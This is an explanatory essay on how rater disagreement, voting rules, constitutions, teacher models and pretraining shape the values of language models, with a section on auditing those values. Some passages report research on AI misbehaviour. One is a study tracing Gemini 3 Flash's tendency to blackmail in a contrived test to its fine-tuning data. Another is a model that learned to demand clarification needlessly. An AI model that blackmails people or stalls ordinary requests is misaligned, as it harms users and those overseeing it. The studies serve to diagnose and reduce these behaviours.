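$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The right side adds up how often raters preferred $a$ to each other answer. The left side adds up how often the reward model predicts that they would, and this sum is larger for answers with higher rewards. An answer with a higher average win rate therefore has a higher reward.

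The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and an equal chance of comparing every pair of answers. But in real training, a prompt has a practically endless number of possible answers, and the model that produces them changes as developers collect more data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also points out this difference from elections. The Borda count can differ from a majority vote only when there are three or more answers.

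Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. If 80 percent of ratings go against mentioning the grant, a model that starts out mentioning it in half its answers will end up mentioning it in about one in a million at a $\beta$ of 0.1. Leaving the grant out is slightly more convenient for most users, but some students may never learn how they could afford college.

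The researchers proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many comparisons it uses. Scores could record how strongly people feel, but they would give the most influence to the people with the most extreme feelings, which the researchers warn could be dangerous. Random errors are less of a concern, because reward learning still ranks answers by their average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every answer.

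The Borda count can also reward raters who lie about their preferences. In the euthanasia example, the 55 percent who favor A could claim to prefer C to B. B's average win rate would fall to 0.45 and C's would rise to 0.5, so A would win with 0.55. A contractor paid by the hour has little reason to do this, but activists might do it if they knew a company trained its chatbot on users' ratings.

### What agreement rates measure

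Several projects have published agreement rates, which tell us how often two people made the same choice. They differ in whom they compare:

| Project | People compared | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Contractors who produced the training data, with one another | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | Unscreened contractors who produced none of it, with one another | 77.3% |
| WebGPT | Contractors with one another | 73% |
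| Reddit summaries | Contractors with one another | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | Researchers with one another | 73% |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Researchers with crowdworkers | About 63% |

Anthropic's figure looks worst, but it measures how often crowdworkers chose as Anthropic's researchers would have, on a sample that the researchers suspected was unrepresentative. It doesn't show that the crowdworkers disagreed with one another more than OpenAI's contractors did.

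Agreement rates also depend on how ties are counted and how many options raters have. Nakano and colleagues counted a tie against a definite choice as half an agreement for WebGPT, while Stiennon and colleagues left out cases of indifference when they compared contractors with researchers. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an earlier OpenAI project, people chose the best of four continuations of a story, and the researchers agreed with one another about 60 percent of the time. That is stronger agreement than the same figure would be with two options, because random choices would match 25 percent of the time with four options and 50 percent with two.

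Even a well-defined agreement rate doesn't show how disagreement is spread across comparisons. Two raters will agree 73 percent of the time if every comparison divides people 84 to 16, since $0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$, but also if everyone agrees on 46 percent of comparisons and splits evenly on the rest. In the second case, more than half of the comparisons have no majority preference for a model to learn from.

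OpenAI also tested whether InstructGPT's reward models had learned the tastes of particular contractors. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested them on the fifth, and repeated this for each group. The models predicted the choices of the groups they were trained on 72.4 percent of the time and those of the held-out group 69.6 percent of the time, so most of what they had learned carried over from one contractor to another.

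That is good evidence of a shared standard within the team, but every contractor had passed the same screening and followed the same instructions. An average can also hide a larger drop in accuracy on contested topics. About 7 percent of the reward model's prompts were sensitive, so if the whole drop of 2.8 points had come from those prompts, accuracy on them would have fallen by about 40 points. This is an extreme case, but it is consistent with the published figures.

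### Taste, unclear requests and values

Most disagreements between raters don't concern moral or political values. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied the datasets MultiPref (about 10,000 comparisons with four raters each) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 with three to five). After leaving out cases in which nobody had more than a slight preference, they found that raters favored different answers in 39 percent of MultiPref's comparisons and 24 percent of HelpSteer2's.

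The researchers then read samples of these cases and classified the causes, often giving more than one for the same case:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in creative writing and the like | 14% | 22% |
| Errors | 14% | 24% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Choice between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

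For instance, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word or a 53-word answer was better for someone choosing between a gold and a silver necklace. The disagreements in the last two rows are closer to being about values. One prompt asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, and raters compared an answer that rejected the idea with one that listed methods.

These causes of disagreement need different remedies. A model can respond to an unclear request with a clarifying question, and a user who wants a shorter answer can ask for one. But shortening an answer that recommends hitting animals wouldn't satisfy someone who objects to hitting them.

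### Asking the same person twice

Raters may disagree with their own earlier judgments as well as with each other. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68 percent of the time. This rose to 74 percent when they had originally called the answer "much better" and fell to 59 percent when they had called it "slightly better".

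The conditions should have favored consistency, because the prompts came from the participants' own ChatGPT histories and the researchers had picked pairs that differed substantially. But with 75 comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 79 percent, and the range could be wider because the same ten people made all the choices.

A rater with a stable preference who mistakenly picks the other answer one time in five would make the same choice on a repeated comparison 68 percent of the time, because $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$. Two such raters with identical preferences would agree with each other just as often. An agreement rate of about 70 percent is therefore weak evidence that raters want different things.

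Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They draw on survey research going back to 1964, when Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Researchers call such answers "non-attitudes" because people give them without having an opinion. In other cases, people form a preference on the spot, based on whatever stands out in the question.

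Part of their evidence comes from PRISM, Kirk and colleagues' dataset of rated conversations, in which they found 44 cases where a participant scored identical exchanges at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as preferences formed on the spot. One participant rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. Another scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model both 87 and 54.

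The researchers selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the cases don't show how common inconsistency is. PRISM's participants also scored up to four answers side by side, so a plain greeting could score 10 next to a charming one and 100 next to a rude one, even if the participant's taste never changed.

The paper also reports that the median PRISM participant gave conflicting scores to 56 percent of similar pairs. Those pairs probably include different models' answers to the same message, which people had good reason to score differently. The paper's wider analysis covers about 44,000 similar pairs, close to the 48,000 or so pairs of answers to the same message that PRISM's 8,011 conversations would produce if every opening message had four answers.

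PluriHarms provides better evidence. It asked 100 people to rate from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points 17 percent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

### Removing inconsistent raters

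Ghafouri and colleagues then asked whether inconsistency affects the final labels. They sorted PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{average variance in random groups of the person's ratings}}$$

A value near 1 means the person's ratings varied as much within a theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the raters at the median, and the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average.

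To imitate a typical small project, the paper repeatedly drew panels of five raters and called a prompt harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50. Panels drawn from the consistent half of the raters and panels drawn from all raters reached different verdicts on 17 prompts. The paper concludes that removing inconsistent raters flips 18.6 percent of majority harm labels.

This percentage is hard to check because the paper doesn't give the number of prompts it covers. Seventeen flips would be 18.6 percent of about 91 prompts. But panels from the inconsistent half also changed 11 verdicts, and all 28 flips would be 18.6 percent of about 150 prompts. If the percentage counts both sets, removing inconsistent raters changed only about 11 percent of labels.

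Some of the flips would probably have happened with a random half of the raters, since any half differs a little from the whole, but the researchers don't report that comparison. The 13-point difference is between the two halves, so removing the lower-scoring half would raise the overall average by only about half as much.

A more basic problem is that the formula compares ratings of different prompts, so it can count careful judgment as inconsistency. A person who scores a harmless question about privacy 5 and a request to stalk someone 95 has a high variance within the theme, while a person who gives 90 to anything that mentions privacy has a low one. Removing "inconsistent" raters could therefore remove people who judge each request on its merits.

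Whatever the measure captures, removing these raters would make the labels stricter. It would change whose idea of harm the model learns, though a developer might think of it as routine cleaning. Age, politics, education and other recorded traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so a developer couldn't avoid the problem by screening applicants on them. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters improves reward models. Stiennon and colleagues had tried leaving out contractors with low agreement rates, and it didn't help.

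Repeating some comparisons is a more direct check. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5 percent of the ratings in a 10,000-rating project would add only $250 to a $5,000 budget. This would identify people who choose at random, but not a person who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while everyone else takes it to mean "informative".

### Majority vote

When several people rate the same comparison, the usual method is to keep only the majority's choice, which removes some mistakes. Stiennon and colleagues found that a single contractor matched the researchers' choice 72 percent of the time, and the majority of three contractors matched it 77 percent of the time. If the contractors had disagreed with the researchers independently of one another, the majority would have matched about 81 percent of the time, so the contractors probably shared some of those disagreements.

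Majority voting also removes minority views, and removes them more thoroughly as more raters vote on each comparison. If 70 percent of people prefer one of two answers, it wins 70 percent of comparisons with one rater, 78 percent with three, and 92 percent with eleven. The reward gap between the two answers grows from 0.85 to 1.29 to 2.47, and preference optimization then amplifies it further.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) suggests that majority labels make models overconfident on the cases people dispute. Its evidence comes from one dataset of hateful and offensive posts, where a 2–1 split might just mean one person misread the post. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites an earlier finding that majority votes can under-represent some demographic groups.

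The tie-breaking rule also matters when the number of raters is even. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the choices of experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref, where two of each judged every comparison. The two experts disagreed half the time, so their "majority" choice often depended on how Jha broke ties. Depending on the rule, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners in 2.5 to 29.8 percent of comparisons.

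Jha's main analysis avoids this by using only the 2,885 comparisons in which both experts agreed with each other and both crowdworkers agreed with each other. The experts and crowdworkers still chose opposite winners in 9.2 percent of these. Jha attributes this to who was hired, but chance could also explain it. If, in every comparison, 80 percent of experts and 80 percent of crowdworkers preferred the same answer, two unanimous pairs would still choose opposite winners about 11 percent of the time. The result is therefore better evidence that two raters per group are too few than that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

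### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can instead train on every rating. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each answer, so if two people choose A, one chooses B and one calls it a tie, A gets 62.5 percent of the vote. Ali and colleagues found that keeping all ratings reduced toxicity more than majority voting did.

Training a reward model on every rating doesn't ensure that it will be less confident when raters disagree. Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on MultiPref's majority labels and another on all its labels. On comparisons where raters agreed, the first model gave the answer it scored higher an average 79 percent chance of winning, and the second gave it 67 percent. The second model was less confident overall, but each model was about as confident when raters were divided as when they agreed.

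*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, reward models trained on comparisons with opposite preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as the format of the text.

A single score also can't distinguish an answer that everyone finds acceptable from one that half of people love and half hate. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore predict a range of scores for each answer. In one version, the range has an average $\mu$ and a spread $s$, and the chance that a rater prefers A is

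$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's average is 1 point higher and both spreads are 0.5, A wins 92 percent of the time. With spreads of 2, it wins only 64 percent of the time, because opinions on both answers vary so much.

They tested the idea on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset, in which some raters judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on both kinds of rating scored the harmful answer higher on 25 percent of jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a model into misbehaving. A version that predicted a range of scores for each answer did so on 32 percent when the researchers compared the averages. When they compared the bottom 1 percent of each range instead, the figure fell to 13 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions of helpfulness was only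 2 points lower than the standard model's. They didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

On political questions, judging each answer by its lowest score would favor answers that no rater strongly dislikes. These could be even-handed answers or bland refusals, so using this method is also a choice of values.

Predicting a range of ratings takes more data. According to *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), the fine-tuned models it uses for comparison need thousands of examples, each labeled by several people. But predicting a range would help most on disputed examples, where ordinary reward models are weakest. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), the correlation between reward models' scores and people's average ratings was 0.33 overall and close to zero in one subset of the most disputed examples.

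### Separate reward models and unequal weights

A developer could also train a reward model for each group. In the euthanasia example, one would favor A and the other B, and neither group would outvote the other. This requires knowing who made each rating, which many public datasets don't include. Jha couldn't use HelpSteer2 because its published version had no rater identities, and couldn't use PRISM because only one person rated each conversation.

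Training a separate reward model for each group divides the data, so 20,000 comparisons split across five equal groups leave 4,000 for each model. Members of a group may also disagree among themselves, and *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) acknowledges that its approach can mistake noise for a meaningful difference. Finally, someone has to decide which reward model should shape each user's answers. Matching users to raters like themselves might please them, but supporters of euthanasia could then hear only arguments in favor of it.

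InstructGPT's researchers suggested giving more weight to the people an answer affects, for instance when a text could harm a minority group. In the Pell Grant example, 20 percent of raters come from low-income families and want the information, and 80 percent would rather not see it. The table shows the effect of counting each low-income rater more than once, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a model that starts out undecided:

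| Weight of each low-income rater | Weighted share who want the information | Answers that include it after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | About 0.0001% |
| 3 | 43% | 5% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 56% | 90% |

The outcome depends heavily on whether the weight is 3 or 5, and no formula can determine which is fair. The developer also has to decide who counts as affected, which is harder for abortion or immigration than for a grant with an income limit. Extra weight also makes the result depend on fewer people. If 8 of 40 raters have a weight of 5 and the rest have a weight of 1, the effective number of contributors falls to about 22.

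### What can be done about writers

These methods need several judgments of the same thing, which demonstrations seldom provide. *REALM* (2026) proposes tracking who supplied each label during supervised fine-tuning and giving more influence to the people it estimates to be more expert. This makes sense when some people know the right answer and others don't, but on a moral question such as euthanasia, it could treat an unpopular opinion as a lack of expertise.

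Writers, unlike raters, can describe a disagreement in the answer itself. For example, a developer can instruct writers to describe the main positions on euthanasia and say who holds them, and SFT will teach the model to do the same. Raters can reward such an answer only if the model already produces one.

Writers could also discuss difficult prompts before answering them. When Stiennon and colleagues discussed comparisons among themselves, their agreement rate rose from between 65 and 80 percent to about 95 percent. Discussion takes time, though, and people can end up agreeing either because someone noticed a mistake or because the most senior person spoke first.

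## When models write the answers and do the rating

Discussing hard prompts, repeating comparisons and collecting several demonstrations for one prompt all take people's time. A model can write an answer or choose between two in seconds, so developers now give models a large share of both jobs. A model whose answers serve as demonstrations for another model is called a teacher model. The values in the data may now come from the people who wrote instructions for the models that write or rate answers, the people who trained those models, or the text the models learned from in pretraining.

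### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues described the best-known method for replacing raters in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). They trained an Anthropic assistant to be harmless without any human ratings of harm. They wrote 16 principles, which they called a constitution, and had models write the example answers and do the rating.

To produce demonstrations, the researchers started with an assistant trained on human ratings only to be helpful. They gave it prompts meant to provoke bad behavior, such as a request for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, and it often complied. They then told it to criticize its own answer according to one of the principles, picked at random, and to rewrite the answer. They did this four times for each prompt and used the rewritten answers to fine-tune a pretrained model. People had written 42,496 of the 182,831 prompts, and a model had written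 the rest.

The fine-tuned model answered each prompt twice. A second model then received both answers as a multiple-choice question, together with a principle. One principle was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The probability that the second model gave to each answer became the rating. The researchers mixed these 182,831 comparisons about harm with 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, and trained one reward model on all of them.

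A model that gives probabilities can stand in for a crowd of raters who disagree. If it gives A a probability of 0.8, training treats the comparison as if 80 percent of raters had chosen A, which implies a reward gap of $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.39. When the researchers had the model reason in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and an assistant trained on them gave more extreme answers. They therefore forced every probability into the range from 0.4 to 0.6, in effect choosing how much their artificial crowd would disagree. This limits the reward gap for any one pair to about 0.41. Even then, with a $\beta$ of 0.1 and a starting model that gives both answers equal probability, the favored answer would end up with 98 percent of the pair's combined probability.

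Crowdworkers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human ratings of harm, but the test instructions favored the new assistant. The human ratings came from Anthropic's project earlier that year, in which crowdworkers had often rewarded evasive answers. For the new test, the researchers told crowdworkers to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones. The older data might have produced a better assistant if the original raters had received the same instruction.

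### Authors, trainers and pretraining text

The people who write the principles have a great deal of influence. One of 16 principles was drawn at random for each comparison, so each principle applied to about 11,400 comparisons. A researcher who reworded one principle changed the question used in all of those. By comparison, the average InstructGPT contractor ranked answers to about 830 prompts.

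Developers can also change principles quickly. One overtrained version of Anthropic's assistant correctly denied that white people are superior to other races, then assured the user that they were valued and worthy exactly as they were. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage such overreactions and saw an improvement without collecting new ratings. They acknowledged that they had chosen the principles in a fairly ad hoc way and thought a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop them.

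But the authors didn't define "wise" or "polite". Suppose the rating model has to choose between two replies to the woman whose sister won't come to her interfaith wedding, one that sounds like a religious elder and one that sounds like a secular therapist. Either could come from a wise, polite and friendly person. The rating model was usually a plain pretrained model given a few examples of the task, so its choice would depend largely on how its pretraining text described wisdom.

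Earlier human raters had some influence too, because the assistant that rewrote the answers had learned from their judgments of which answers were more helpful. If those raters liked a chatty tone, the new model could learn it from the rewritten answers, even though no principle mentioned it.

### What developers say they do now

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It explains at length why the company wants them to behave in certain ways, whereas an earlier one listed separate principles. Anthropic uses Claude to turn the document into training data, including conversations, answers that fit the constitution and rankings of possible answers. A single document can so shape the prompts, demonstrations and ratings, although Anthropic doesn't say how much of Claude's training data is made this way.

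OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's published standard as a target for training and evaluation. It leaves out the training methods because they may change while the intended behavior stays the same. Readers can therefore learn the rule, but often not whether a person or a model applied it.

More is known about open projects such as Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, which learned from demonstrations by two other models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1. Both companies are Chinese, so the American nonprofit's model may have picked up some of its character from the choices of developers in China.

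### Swapping the answers

*Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) investigates how much the choice of teacher matters. It comes from the Google DeepMind team that had traced many of Gemini's safety traits to supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team had tried to remove unwanted traits by deleting the demonstrations that displayed them, but this worked surprisingly badly.

To find out why, the team studied three habits of Gemini 3 Flash:

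| Trait | How the team measured it |
|---|---|
| Date confusion | How often the model doubted that it was 2026 when it summarized documents from that year |
| Blackmail | How often the model used an opportunity for blackmail in a highly contrived scenario |
| Negative emotion | How strongly the model expressed distress when told repeatedly that it was wrong |

The researchers picked 10,000 random prompts from Olmo's SFT data and assembled four sets of answers to them: Olmo's original answers and one new set each from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1. They then trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set. Because the prompts were the same, any difference between the resulting models had to come from the answers or from chance variation between training runs.

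Date confusion and blackmail depended largely on the teacher. Both traits persisted when Gemini wrote the answers, but not when the answers came from Olmo's data. The Kimi and GLM results followed the same pattern. But the trained models showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's, and who had written the answers made little difference. Something in Gemini's own prompts, or in the answers to those particular prompts, may bring it out. Pretraining also seems to matter, because Olmo's base model scored much lower than Gemini's after training on the same data.

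### Why deletion failed

The team then looked for the answers that carried each trait. For date confusion, they singled out the 734 prompts for which either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date. For blackmail, they singled out the 540 for which either answer involved roleplay. These are 7 and 5 percent of the prompts. The researchers changed what the model saw on these prompts and on the rest:

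| Answers to the selected prompts | Answers to all other prompts | Was the trait present? |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Yes |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | No |
| None (prompts deleted) | Gemini's | Yes |
| None (prompts deleted) | Olmo's | No |

Replacing Gemini's answers to a small set of prompts removed the trait, while deleting the same prompts had almost no effect.

One explanation is that a deleted demonstration adds nothing to the SFT training loss, so the model learns how to treat dates from the 9,266 Gemini answers that remain. A replacement answer trains it to treat dates differently. The team couldn't tell whether the remaining answers contained mild traces of the trait or whether the model learned a general Gemini-like character from them.

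The evidence is stronger for date confusion than for blackmail. Almost every change to the data affected blackmail, including using Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts where a model had refused a request. The Olmo model itself also seldom noticed the opportunity for blackmail, so its good score probably reflects limited ability. Limited ability can't fully explain the results for Gemini 3 Flash, though. After training on Olmo's answers, it noticed the opportunity only slightly less often, but when it did notice, it was the least likely to blackmail.

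If a developer found that one contractor had pushed a personal view in demonstrations about religion, deleting those demonstrations would leave the same person's answers about funerals, marriage and schools, from which the model could still pick up the view. Having other people answer the deleted prompts would probably work better. Deletion may be more effective against a person than against a teacher model, because a contractor has usually written only a small share of the remaining answers, whereas Gemini had written all of them in the experiment. The developer could also delete everything the contractor wrote, if it had kept a record of who wrote what.

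### Turning a list of traits into training data

In its next post, the Google DeepMind team tried to add good traits to Gemini 3 Flash instead of removing bad ones. The researchers wrote a short list of traits and had models expand it into two kinds of training data. Between pretraining and SFT, the team trained Gemini on documents about how it has these traits. It then trained Gemini on chats in which an assistant demonstrated them. A model wrote each chat answer with the relevant trait in its instructions, and the team removed those instructions before training.

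The chats worked well, even in situations unlike the training examples. Each chat contained only one question and answer, but the trained model also did better in long conversations with a user whose delusions kept growing. The documents were harder to use. They made the model much better at listing the desired values when someone asked for important principles, but early versions didn't reliably act on those values. The team spent many weeks on document training without good results, and it often damaged the model's other abilities.

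Training on the chats gave the model some habits that nobody had chosen. In an early attempt to teach "appropriate agency", the researchers included many examples of the assistant asking a user to clarify a vague request. Each example was reasonable, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even for "What is 1+1?"

More than a fifth of the examples also opened with an emotionally validating remark, and more than a fifth opened with a direct verdict on the user's premise. The team deleted the examples with either pattern and retrained the model. Validating openings fell only from 26 to 20 percent of answers, and direct verdicts from 52 to 41 percent. Some of the remaining cases may come from Gemini's ordinary training data, but the result again suggests that deleting examples is a weak way to remove a pattern.

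The people who write a list of traits can therefore strongly influence a model's behavior, but the model that writes the examples adds mannerisms of its own. A developer who reads only the list, or only a few of the chats, won't notice them.

### Reward models that favor love or freedom

Pretraining can affect a reward model's scores even when people supply all the ratings it learns from, because developers normally build reward models from existing language models. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading public reward models, each based on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They were following up a 2025 result in which two reward models by the same developer, trained on the same comparisons, scored one-word answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma-based model scored versions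 of "Love" highest, while the Llama-based model scored versions of "Freedom" highest.

The larger study used 54 variations of such questions, half about the best thing and half about the worst. The researchers compared how the reward models ranked words from two categories that psychologists use. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals, and "communion" words, such as "friends" and "relationships", concern ties to other people.

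On the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based ones did. The pattern reversed on the negative questions. The differences were about 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random ranking from the model family that ranked a category higher would be above a random ranking from the other family about 61 percent of the time. The ten highest-scoring words included an average of five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models.

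These ten reward models differed in their training, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own from small Llama and Gemma chat models, using identical data and settings. On a dataset of about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models stopped narrowing about a third of the way through training. In other runs, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A reward model based on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Many public datasets, including MultiPref, contain far fewer.

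The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma differed in the same way in the probabilities they gave these words, so the difference probably began in pretraining. In preference optimization, a developer who builds both the reference model and the reward model from Llama may get a lean toward agency from each.

The scores are mostly for single words, though, and we can't infer from a lean toward "Freedom" what a finished chatbot would write about abortion or immigration. The study also compares model families with each other, so it can't show which family is closer to what the raters wanted. It does show that two developers can use the same ratings and end up with different reward models.

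### Who writes the principles

A few people usually have the greatest say over written principles. *Claude's Constitution* names Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and also credits three other people, "several Claude models" and many other contributors. Anthropic also asked outside experts for feedback. At OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec. Any employee can propose changes and staff from several departments approve the final text, but the company's thousands of contractors can do neither.

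A small team also wrote InstructGPT's guidelines, but contractors decided what vague rules meant. When a model applies the rules, the model decides instead. Claude models were also involved in writing the constitution, so an earlier model's leanings could influence the document that Anthropic uses to train later ones.

People still write many of the examples that show what a rule means. OpenAI's Model Spec contains short prompts, usually with one answer that follows the rules and one that breaks them, so each example works as both a demonstration and a comparison. In one, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. The approved answer provides a plan, and the rejected answer first raises ethical questions about selling tobacco. Many doctors would prefer the rejected answer, but a model that follows the Spec will give the approved one.

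Developers still pay specialists to write demonstrations, and they still ask people to write rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. OpenAI argues that people will have to keep deciding which trade-offs between values are right even as models improve, because greater intelligence doesn't settle that question.

### Asking the public

Both companies have tried to consult more people. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. Three of the answers represented different realistic opinions about how a model should respond, so participants had a better choice than raters usually get. They also explained their rankings and wrote their own rubrics. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

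The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time. If that figure counts pairs of answers, random rankings would agree half the time. The largest disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

This is only indirect evidence that the public agrees with the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, and acknowledges that this probably influenced how it interpreted the rules. One rule is that the model should "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", which can be interpreted in many ways. The ranking model's rankings may have matched participants' rankings partly because it had learned what people like, regardless of the Spec. Having the same model rank the answers without the Spec would show how much of the agreement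 came from the Spec.

The survey led to some changes. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), OpenAI clarified its rules on political content for a broad audience but declined to allow erotica or political content tailored to particular groups. OpenAI explained that participants had judged individual answers without having to consider wider risks, such as mass political manipulation. It also said that public input was less likely to change its highest-ranking rules.

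In Coyne's terms, the participants provided evidence but had no authority. They didn't vote on the proposed changes or check whether the new wording matched what they had meant. OpenAI chose the prompts, interpreted the rankings and made the final decisions. The company's caution about tailored propaganda may well be wise, but it means 1,000 people couldn't overrule the much smaller group that writes the Spec.

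Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes meetings with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. The company hopes the meetings will inform Claude's constitution and the values it trains into the model, but it names no changes to the constitution so far. One participant told Scientific American that everyone at his meeting was eager to listen, but it was unclear what would happen with the information.

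The meetings did lead to an experiment. Some of the scholars had discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience for a person under pressure. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that it could call in the middle of a task for a brief reminder of its ethical commitments. Claude often used the tool just before taking an action with serious consequences, and misaligned behavior fell markedly on several internal tests. Anthropic doesn't yet know how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from the pause to call the tool.

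## Auditing whose values a model carries

A company can consult clergy or survey 1,000 people without their views reaching its model. A regulator, customer or researcher who wants to know whose values did reach it can take five steps:

1. Ask for records of who wrote, who rated and under what guidelines.
2. Measure the stances in the demonstrations and the value gap in the comparisons.
3. Put survey questions to the finished model and the reward model.
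4. Compare versions of the model saved before and after each training stage.
5. Replace one source of data and retrain.

The last steps give the best evidence about causes but require the developer's cooperation. Someone who can use only the public chatbot can do little more than survey it.

### Asking for the records

In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents on six families of models (GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen) for answers to ten questions, such as who chose the model's objectives and how the company hired its annotators. Chalkidis graded what the developers disclosed from 0 (no information) to 4 (complete by the standards of open science).

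Only the GPT, Claude and Llama documents contained high-quality information, and only for early versions, from 2022 and 2023. Even these had large gaps. Meta reported about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2, but not how many people made them or who they were. The Gemma documents didn't answer six of the ten questions at all. Among the developers of the six families, only Anthropic published preference data from its project. By 2025, the latest documents from OpenAI and Anthropic didn't explain whether the companies still used human-collected data, or how.

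One person assigned the grades. A company that publishes nothing may still have collected its data carefully. Records are also easy to misread. OpenAI's customers supplied only prompts, and contractors ranked the answers, but Chalkidis thought the customers had made the comparisons and found it unclear how OpenAI had collected them without training the customers.

An auditor should ask for an identifier for every writer and rater, the number of ratings per comparison, the screening test, and the guidelines in force on each date. With the identifiers, the auditor can calculate how much of the work a few people did and check whether raters were consistent on repeated items. The auditor also needs a list of the filters applied to the data. For example, Anthropic left out comparisons in which a crowdworker had only the weakest preference, and Meta dropped pairs of similar answers when it trained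 Llama 3.

Good records can rule out some people as direct sources of a model's values. For example, if a model wrote every example answer about immigration, no hired writer directly supplied a stance on it. But the records show only who had a chance to influence the model, and some of those people may have had no effect on it.

### What the demonstrations and comparisons contain

Next, the auditor can pick out the demonstrations that resemble the test questions, label the stance of each as Bhatia and colleagues did, and break the results down by author.

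Broader labels are less useful. Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*, sorted training data into seven value categories drawn from philosophy and related fields. Five researchers labeled 6,501 exchanges from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and trained a classifier to label the rest, along with two other datasets. In a check of 500 of the classifier's labels, 84 percent were correct.

| Data | Seeking information or knowledge | Justice and rights |
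|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | 83.8% | 0.04% |
| Alpaca, with answers by GPT-4 | 93.0% | 0.17% |
| HH-RLHF, preferred answers | 65.6% | 1.76% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected answers | 65.5% | 1.76% |

This is good evidence that justice and rights seldom come up. But the labels often describe the subject of an exchange rather than the position the answer takes. In one exchange in the "civility and tolerance" category, the question is how to make society less beneficial to women, and the preferred answer suggests redefining the word "woman".

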